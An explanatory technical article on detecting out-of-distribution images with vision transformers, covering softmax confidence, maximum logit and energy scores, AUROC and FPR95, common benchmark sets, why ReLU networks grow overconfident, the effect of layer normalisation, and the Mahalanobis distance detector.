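# Out-of-distribution detection in vision transformers: softmax confidence, embedding distance, and where they fail

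## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what does a vision transformer give it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting, while a trained model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. For an image classifier, these are mostly pictures of things outside its classes. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A classifier trained on it will still assign a photograph of a mountain to one of those classes, with a probability attached, because the ten probabilities must add up to one and there is no "none of these" option. An OOD detector uses numbers the model has already computed to decide whether to accept its answer. In vision transformers, a family of image models that dates from 2020, detectors commonly use two such signals: how large the top probability is, and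 how far the model's internal representation of the image lies from those of the training images.

A classifier's wrong answer does the most harm when it looks just like a right one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that fail silently, giving badly wrong answers with high confidence, such as a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses in difficult cases it should flag for a human. For driving, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say the system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene or object it never saw in training. Unusual scenes do occur on ordinary roads. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, reported that Zoox, Amazon's self-driving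 subsidiary, recalled all of its vehicles after one apparently drove into an emergency fire scene obscured by smoke. The stakes can also be trivial. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that should reject selfies instead of naming a dish.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same kind of data as the training set and show one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images do not come from the training distribution. What counts as OOD is open to some argument, because test images can differ from the training images in two distinct ways.

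Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it as the case where the training and test labels do not overlap. Covariate shift is a change in how familiar things look. The distribution of images $p(x)$ changes, while the relation between an image and its correct label, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a driving example of each. Semantic shift occurs when a system that has no class for bicycles encounters one, and covariate shift occurs when a system that has classes for all the relevant objects has to work at night.

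By the usual convention, only new classes count as OOD. A blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a good classifier should name it rather than refuse, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite. They also run a stricter evaluation, "full-spectrum" detection, which adds images with changed conditions to the ID side and requires the detector to accept them while still rejecting new classes. All the current approaches they tried did considerably worse on this evaluation. However, Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, designers may want a very conservative model that makes predictions only for images exactly like its training data.

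Whether an image is OOD depends on the data the model was trained on. CIFAR-100 is a related dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred other classes, including kinds of fish, flowers, trees, household devices and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog is ID for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-100. Researchers run the test with each dataset in turn as the ID one.

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on how closely the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. Images that closely resemble the training classes are called near-OOD, and images that plainly differ from them are called far-OOD. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with a model trained on CIFAR-100. For that model, street photographs of house numbers from SVHN are far-OOD, while CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because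 both CIFAR datasets contain many animals and vehicles. The overlap can be very close in the other direction too, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 should accept a truck, which is one of its classes, but reject a pickup truck, which is a CIFAR-100 class.

*COOkeD* (2025) uses a slightly different distinction, in which near-OOD images differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD images also differ in visual style, which gives a detector an extra cue. Neither rule is easy to apply to ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, because almost any object is close to one of those classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort the ImageNet test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them, so "near" in an ImageNet result reflects difficulty for those detectors more than any measured similarity between classes.

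### One image through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original vision transformer (ViT), which takes an architecture built for text and feeds it pieces of images instead of words. Work on OOD detection often uses the paper's Base model with 16×16-pixel patches, written ViT-B/16, so this section follows one picture through it.

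For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the model cuts the image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector called a patch embedding. In ViT-B this vector also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds an extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts from the same learned values for every image. The model uses it to gather the information needed for classification. The model also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, because it would otherwise have no information about where in the picture each patch came from.

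The sequence now passes through twelve layers, each with two parts. The first is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. The model computes three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted sum of the values. The class token can therefore draw on any patch at any layer. ViT-B runs self-attention twelve times in parallel in each layer, with different learned parameters each time. The second part is a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. The model normalises the tokens before each part, then adds the part's output to the unnormalised tokens.

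After the twelfth layer the classifier discards everything except the class token. A final layer normalisation recentres and rescales its 768 numbers, then applies a learned scale and shift to each. The result is the image's embedding, $h$, which papers also call the pre-logit feature. One linear layer, the head, turns it into a raw score for each of the $K$ classes. These scores are the logits:

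$$z = Wh + b.$$

Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest probability is the model's answer.

A detector can use the model's final output or the embedding just before the head. From the output, it takes the largest of the $p_c$, the softmax confidence, also called the "maximum softmax probability" (MSP). From the embedding $h$, it measures the distance to the embeddings of the training images. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021), an early OOD detector built on a vision transformer, uses the final class token in both ways. Detectors of this kind are post-hoc, meaning they work on an existing model without retraining it, which is important when retraining takes a lot of compute.

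Softmax confidence and embedding distance are computed from the same 768 numbers, but they are not interchangeable. With ten classes, the head maps those numbers to ten logits, so an embedding can move in at least 758 independent directions without changing any logit. An image's embedding could therefore be far from that of every training image and still produce the same class probabilities as an ordinary image of a truck.

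A ViT's pretraining data may include classes that later count as OOD. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrain their models on a very large dataset, such as ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. They then replace the head with one for the classes they want and fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue training it on a smaller dataset. A ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has no output for "mountain", but its pretraining data may well have included thousands of mountain images. A mountain is still OOD because it isn't one of the classes the fine-tuned model has outputs for.

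### A score and a threshold

Every detector uses a score $s(x)$ and a cut-off $\tau$. It accepts the image as ID if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Softmax confidence can serve as the score directly because higher values mean a more familiar image, but a distance must be negated because it is larger for less familiar images. The algorithm in OODformer uses separate cut-offs for distance and confidence, and flags an image that fails either.

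The cut-off $\tau$ is normally chosen using only ID images, because nobody can collect in advance a representative sample of everything a deployed classifier might encounter. Practitioners score a few thousand held-out ID images and set $\tau$ so that, say, 95% of them pass. This determines how many ID images the detector will wrongly reject, but not how many out-of-distribution images it will accept.

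Softmax confidence and embedding distance rely on the same assumption. Koner and colleagues write that an OOD image should ideally get clearly lower softmax confidence than ID images, and that its embedding should be much less similar to the nearest class average. They reason that an unfamiliar object has some new or altered attributes, and that the transformer's features will reflect the difference. They show an example where this seems to happen. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, the class token attends mostly to the truck in a photograph of a truck. In a photograph of a mountain, it attends mostly to the sky and water, and the embedding is less similar to any known class.

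The assumption that unfamiliar images score lower is reasonable, but ordinary training does not enforce it. The standard loss rewards the model only for telling the known classes apart, so one has to measure whether the assumption holds for each model and each kind of unfamiliar image.

### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector scores ten images. The five ID images get 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The five OOD images get 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The groups overlap, so every choice of cut-off involves a trade:

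| Accept scores of at least | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off without picking a cut-off. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, which is the interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel use. The five ID and five OOD images here form 25 such pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than four, all but the one at 0.92, and the ID image at 0.60 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25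 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useless as a probability and still be quite good at ranking inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its softmax confidence averaged 91%, even though the images contained no digits. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because the real digits mostly scored higher.

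For comparison, Fort and colleagues tried the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 task themselves, looking at one image at a time and picking out those that belonged to the CIFAR-10 classes. They estimated their AUROC at roughly 96% and do not claim that this is the best a person could do.

FPR95 instead uses a single cut-off, the one that accepts 95% of ID images, and measures the share of OOD images accepted there, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the closest option is to accept all five, which also lets in two of the five OOD images, or 40%. Accepting four of the five ID images would let in one OOD image, or 20%. Much of that 40% comes from the single hard ID image at 0.60, and FPR95 is more sensitive to such images than AUROC is.

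Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD images, so their false positive rate at 95% is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the ten-image example, catching all five OOD images means rejecting every image that scores 0.92 or lower, which includes three of the five ID images. The rate is therefore 60%, compared with 40% when ID images are the positive class. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

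Neither measure depends on how rare OOD images are in practice. If a detector with an FPR95 of 20% sees 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, it catches 80 of the OOD images. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, which is 495 false alarms, so about six in seven flags are mistaken. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about AUROC for this reason and report a second measure that does depend on the proportion of OOD images.

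### The usual test sets

Researchers test a detector by taking a model trained on one dataset and mixing that dataset's test images with images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with it. The table lists the most common sets, grouped as Zhang and colleagues group them. Several of the sizes come from *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, and the descriptions of the changed-condition sets come from *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

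| Test set | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 10 and 100 classes | Near-OOD for each other |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of everyday objects | Near-OOD for CIFAR |
| SVHN | House-number digits | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images, each checked by hand | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
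| iNaturalist | 10,000 images of 110 plant species | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| Textures | 5,640 images showing one of 47 patterns | Far-OOD for ImageNet and CIFAR |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied images that human labellers judged to be OOD | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet classes under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather | Changed conditions, still ID |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet classes as sketches, paintings and cartoons | Changed conditions, still ID |

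Hand inspection found images of ImageNet's own classes in several of the older sets. ImageNet's validation set also contains OOD images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that a recent relabelling project had been unable to place in any of the 1,000 classes, and confirmed 655 as OOD. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The people who built ImageNet had mistaken these images for members of a known class, and detectors have great difficulty with them too. Across eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 21 post-hoc detectors, the best pairing had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Models that match images against text labels did better in some set-ups, but no combination tested got below 51%.

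## How does softmax confidence flag an image, and why can it be high on an unknown one?

In terms of the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, of which $z_{\max}$ is the largest, softmax confidence is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The score needs no training data or second pass through the model, and its only setting is the cut-off $\tau$. Sjögren and Trygg (2021) write in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* that they often see it in deployed systems because it is so simple.

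Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score as a baseline in 2016, but they already distrusted it as a probability. The exponential grows so fast that a small rise in one logit can greatly change the output, so softmax rarely spreads its probability evenly, even when the input has nothing to do with any class. As with the random noise described earlier, known images still mostly scored higher than unknown ones. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes a mean confidence of 72%, compared with 10% for an even spread, but the AUROC was still 95%. For a CIFAR-100 network, the mean was 56% and the AUROC was 91%. Their weakest image result came from pairing handwritten digits with unfamiliar printed characters. The printed characters got a mean confidence of 92%, and the AUROC fell to 85%.

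### What the training loss rewards

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy loss. For one training image whose correct class is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, which is negative, and its slope with respect to any other logit is that class's probability, which is positive. A training step therefore tends to raise the correct logit and lower the rest. The slopes shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never quite reach zero, so extended training leaves most training images with high confidence. A new photograph of a truck has wheels and a cab like those of the training trucks, and these features raise the truck logit. An image with few of those features tends to produce flatter logits with a lower peak, a pattern that *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution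 Detection* (2025) describes for OOD images.

The loss does not enforce that pattern, though. A model with a very low loss can give an image of a mountain a 99% or a 15% probability of being a truck, and training favours neither. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial clusters of points in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, and transformers trained on cross-entropy alone classified OOD points as in-distribution.

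Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested a loss that does reward low confidence on some inputs. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and noise images, with equal probabilities across all ten classes as the target for the noise. Mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On SVHN's house numbers, which the network never saw in training, it fell from 80.0% to 32.7%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the near-OOD images on which detectors most need improvement, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

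### Softmax keeps only the differences between logits

Suppose a three-class model gives three images the logits below. The last two columns hold scores defined further down.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 4) | 0.936 | 8 | 8.07 |
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 5 | 5.07 |
| (1, −2, −3) | 0.936 | 1 | 1.07 |

The confidence is the same in every row. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_{\max}}$:

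$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)}}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on how far the top logit is ahead of the others, so adding the same number to every logit has no effect. In each row the gaps are 3 and 4, so the confidence is $1/(1 + 0.050 + 0.018) = 0.936$. An image that fits one class well can therefore get the same score as an image that fits all of them badly.

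Two common alternatives keep the overall level. One is the maximum logit, $z_{\max}$ itself, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed as a new baseline for models with many classes. The other is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which combines all the logits:

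$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Strictly, "energy" is the negative of this quantity, so familiar images have low energy, but detectors flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar image. The log-sum-exp formula is a smoothed maximum that always lies between $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\max} + \log K$.

The three scores are tied together by an identity that Liu and colleagues derive:

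$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = z_{\max} - s_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD images. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN digit softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Cross-entropy loss also depends only on the gaps between logits, so it would be equal for all three rows of the table, and training does not directly favor putting familiar images in the top row and unfamiliar ones in the bottom row. Liu and colleagues argue that training does raise the score of ID images, since it raises the correct logit, which dominates the sum. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a model could reduce its loss just as well by lowering the wrong logits and leaving the correct one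 unchanged.

On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax confidence to energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and softmax confidence had the better AUROC on two of the six sets (88.5% against 85.2% on Textures, and 91.9% against 91.0% on SVHN). Most of the benefit came near the cut-off that accepts 95% of ID images rather than across the whole ranking.

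### Similar classes share the probability

The maximum logit has a clearer advantage when a model has many classes, some of them nearly alike. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes sees a photograph of a husky and assigns a logit of 12 to each of two similar dog breeds and 0 to every other class. The two breeds split the probability, so the softmax confidence is just under 0.50. For an unfamiliar object, the classifier assigns a logit of 7 to one class and 0 to the rest, which gives a confidence of 0.52. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the unknown object as slightly more familiar than the husky, while the maximum logit ranks the husky well ahead, at 12 against 7.

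Hendrycks and colleagues blame this effect for the poor performance of softmax confidence on large datasets, where low confidence may mean only that the exact breed is hard to determine. Their results support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the maximum logit beat softmax confidence by only 0.14 points of AUROC. With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet and tested against scenes from the Places365 dataset, AUROC was 83% for the maximum logit and 79% for softmax confidence. When the training set was Places365 itself, using the maximum logit instead of softmax confidence raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of that gain came from a single set of computer-generated blobs, so the improvement on photographs was smaller than the average gain.

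Softmax loses different information in the three-row table and the husky example. In the table, it discards the overall level of the logits. With the husky, its confidence doesn't reflect how strong the leading class is, because another class is equally strong. LogitGap, a newer score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addresses only the husky problem. It subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one, which gives about 12 for the husky and 7 for the unknown object. It gives 3.5 for every row of the table because it, too, depends only on differences between logits.

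Some ID images remain hard to tell from OOD ones with any of these scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels with images of new classes. Logit-based detectors got an AUROC of only about 60%, because a classifier can be unsure which label applies to an image that isn't OOD.

### Why some networks grow certain far from their training data

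The discussion so far concerns photographs. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence rises on inputs utterly unlike the training data.

Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass on their input and which give zero, the network is linear, and the logits are $z = Vx + u$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $u$. There are finitely many such patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $u$.

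Now take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $r$. The point $rx$ moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it, and since there are finitely many, the line must eventually stay in one region for good. In that region the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = r\,(v_c \cdot x) + u_c,$$

where $v_c$ is row $c$ of $V$. The class with the largest $v_c \cdot x$ pulls away from all the others in proportion to $r$. The gaps grow without limit and softmax confidence approaches 1. The only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which an ordinary trained network would hardly ever violate. If there are two classes and the leader gains 0.1 on its rival for each unit of $r$, then, leaving $u$ aside, confidence is 73% at $r = 10$ and 99.3% at $r = 50$.

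Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax only delays this, because the gaps between them still grow in proportion to $r$. The maximum logit and the energy score also fail if the largest logit rises with $r$. Both scores then rise too, so the detector scores an input as more familiar the further away it gets.

Hein and colleagues also tested the construction on real networks by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They acknowledge that most of these scaled inputs fall outside the valid range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But when they forced the scaled noise back into that range, at least 98.7% of it still got a confidence above 95% in all four networks.

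### What layer normalisation changes in a vision transformer

The proof does not carry over to a vision transformer. Self-attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, and layer normalisation divides by one, so a ViT does not split into linear regions. Layer normalisation also blocks the conclusion. Before its learned scale and shift, the final one gives the 768 numbers of the class token a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their squares then add up to 768, so the vector has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ whatever the image shows. The scale and shift are fixed after training, so they alter this length only within limits. If $w_c$ is the row of the head's weight matrix for class $c$, then

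$$|z_c| \le \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert + |b_c|,$$

and no image can push a logit past that bound.

Multiplying the pixels by a huge factor has a limited effect for the same reason. Each layer of a ViT normalises the patch tokens before the class token attends to them, which divides out the factor. As the factor grows, the input to the class token approaches a limit, and so do the logits.

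Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a more general result of this kind. For idealised networks of infinite width, trained to convergence on a squared-error loss, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their small experiments, an ordinary ReLU network continued its local trend in a straight line beyond the data, while versions with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how the network was trained, because they also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data equally well but still give arbitrarily large outputs.

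This bound on the logits, however, is too loose to be of much use for OOD detection. Suppose a model has 1,000 classes, the learned scale is 1, the shift and biases are 0, and the weight vector for "truck" has length 0.5. An image whose embedding points exactly along that vector gets a truck logit of $0.5 \times 27.7 \approx 13.9$. If the other 999 weight vectors are at right angles to it, their logits are 0, and the confidence is 99.9%.

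The upper bound on confidence must be high in any model that classifies confidently. If a ViT gives its training images of trucks 99.9% confidence, its weights are large enough to give 99.9% to any image whose embedding points the same way. Because embeddings have nearly fixed length, confidence depends mainly on their direction, and cross-entropy training doesn't constrain that direction for unknown images. A photo of a mountain can therefore be classified as a truck with high confidence if its embedding happens to lie along the truck direction, even though layer normalisation rules out the runaway growth in Hein's theorem.

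### Softmax confidence measured on transformers

In 2021, Fort and colleagues took a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and tested it with Places365 as the OOD set. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 82.79%, the maximum logit 89.43%, and a score based on embedding distance 87.35%. The 6.6-point gap between softmax confidence and the maximum logit is wider than the 4 points that Hendrycks and colleagues found for the same pair of datasets on a ResNet-50, so switching to a transformer did not remove the problem of similar classes. These results come from one model and one OOD set, however, and the choice of score may matter less elsewhere.

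Zhou and colleagues give softmax figures for more pairings, as a baseline for their own training method. They fine-tuned DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Here "CIFAR" as an OOD set means whichever of the two the model was not fine-tuned on.

| OOD set | AUROC, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (the other one) | 95.42% | 82.32% |
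| Tiny ImageNet | 97.96% | 93.58% |
| MNIST | 97.50% | 65.40% |
| SVHN | 96.43% | 92.45% |
| Textures | 99.56% | 98.33% |
| Places365 | 98.15% | 95.26% |

The CIFAR-100 model's 65.40% on MNIST is surprising. MNIST consists of white handwritten digits on black, and the benchmark classes it as far-OOD for both models. Yet for the CIFAR-100 model it is by a wide margin the hardest set in the table, harder even than near-OOD CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 75.7%. The CIFAR-10 model, which has the same architecture and pretraining, separates the same digits from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly.

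A misprint is unlikely, because the reported average over the six sets matches the individual figures, and the four other post-hoc detectors that Zhou and colleagues tried on this pairing all scored below 80%. A hundred classes may give a pale stroke on a black background more directions to match by accident than ten classes do, but these figures can't confirm that. They show that a model can assign ordinary confidence to an image that, to a person, looks nothing like the training data.

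On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, softmax confidence in the same preprint scored from 79.26% on SSB-hard to 94.69% on Textures. It scored 82.86% on plant photographs from iNaturalist, which are labelled far-OOD, lower than its 86.46% on the near-OOD set NINCO. This second table needs more care because it lists 42.59% as both the FPR95 and the AUROC of one detector on NINCO, almost certainly a copying error.

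### Calibration, label smoothing and mixup

One remedy for overly high softmax confidence is to calibrate it, which means adjusting the probabilities until, for example, 80% of the images given 80% confidence are classified correctly. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This can change how images rank by confidence. With $T = 2$, the husky from the earlier example gets a confidence of 22% and the unknown object 3%, which reverses their order. As $T$ grows, the ranking approaches that of the largest logit minus the average logit.

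ODIN, a detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), combines temperature scaling with a small change to each image, chosen to widen the softmax gap between ID and OOD images. In its best-known result, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. It did much worse on the DINO transformer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, its average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set was 72.70%, against 97.50% for plain softmax confidence. On the ImageNet subset it was 38.90%, which is worse than chance. These results don't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the image change, so either could be the cause.

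Calibration is a limited remedy because it normally uses ID images, and a model can be perfectly calibrated on those while its confidence on everything else remains arbitrary. Sjögren and Trygg call the idea that OOD inputs get low confidence "far from generally true" and attribute much of the problem to poor calibration. But they doubt that better calibration would be a general solution, since the same number would still have to be used for both prediction and detection.

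Some training techniques reduce overconfidence from the start. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with something slightly lower and shares the remainder among all the classes. *MaxSup* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = \alpha \left( z_y - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j \right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. On a correctly classified image, the bracket is the largest logit minus the average logit. That is also the quantity that high-temperature softmax ranks by, and LogitGap is the same thing up to a constant factor. Label smoothing therefore holds down, on the training images, the very gap that is supposed to mark them as familiar. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is about 9.1 above the others, whereas ordinary cross-entropy always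 rewards a wider gap. Since smoothing makes no demand on OOD images, their gaps need not shrink by the same amount.

Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, also train the model on targets below 100%. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. Mixup, CutMix and one modern recipe that aims for high accuracy narrowed the range of the maximum logits, so those of ID and OOD images overlapped more. This hurt detectors that rely on the model's output or on particular patterns of activation more than detectors that use the geometry or statistics of the features.

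In the same experiment, more accurate classifiers were not always better detectors, contrary to a common belief. Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was +0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, and some detectors showed no decline. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training and kept the architecture fixed, so differences in architecture can't explain the result, but how large the effect is in a vision transformer remains unknown.

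## How is distance in embedding space turned into a detector?

A distance-based detector measures where an embedding lies relative to the training data. Softmax confidence doesn't capture this because it depends only on how the class scores compare with one another. Deciding what counts as far is difficult because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) describes the best-known method. It uses Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from the 1930s that expresses distance in units of the data's own variation.

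### The Mahalanobis detector step by step

The first four steps happen once, after training. The other two happen for each new image.

1. Run the $N$ training images through the model and keep each embedding $h_i$ with its label $y_i$.
2. Average the $N_c$ embeddings of each class to get its mean:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h_i.$$

3. Subtract from every embedding the mean of its own class, and pool the remainders into a single covariance matrix:

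$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top.$$

4. Invert $\Sigma$.
5. Compute the squared distance from the new embedding $h$ to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

6. Use $s(x) = -M(x)$ as the score, and flag the image as OOD if $s(x)$ is below the cut-off $\tau$.

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each number in the embedding around its class mean, and the other entries show how pairs of numbers vary together. Multiplying by the inverse amounts to dividing by those variances.

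Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the class mean is (0, 0), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the two numbers vary independently. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean and the point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{3^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 2.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{1.5^2}{0.25} = 9,$$

so the order flips. Training images often stray 2 units along the first axis, which makes 3 unremarkable. Along the second they typically stray half a unit, and 1.5 is three times that.

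Lee and colleagues also nudged each image's pixels slightly in the direction that raises its score, and combined scores from several layers using weights fitted on a validation set of ID and OOD images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 89.9% for softmax confidence, 93.9% for the plain score and 99.1% with both refinements. To avoid needing OOD images for the fitting, they tried using deliberately altered ID images. Work on vision transformers generally drops both refinements and uses only the final embedding, as Fort and colleagues do.

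### The Gaussian assumption

Lee and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, with its own mean and a covariance that all classes share. Under that model, the log of the density of class $c$ at $h$ is

$$\log p(h \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) + \text{constant},$$

and the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is the one with the highest density at that point.

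Their reason for expecting Gaussian clouds is a link to softmax. Multiplying out the distance gives

$$(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c.$$

Bayes' rule weights each class density by how common the class is, then divides by the sum of the weighted densities to get the class probability. The term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining terms in the exponent are linear in $h$, so the result is a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$.

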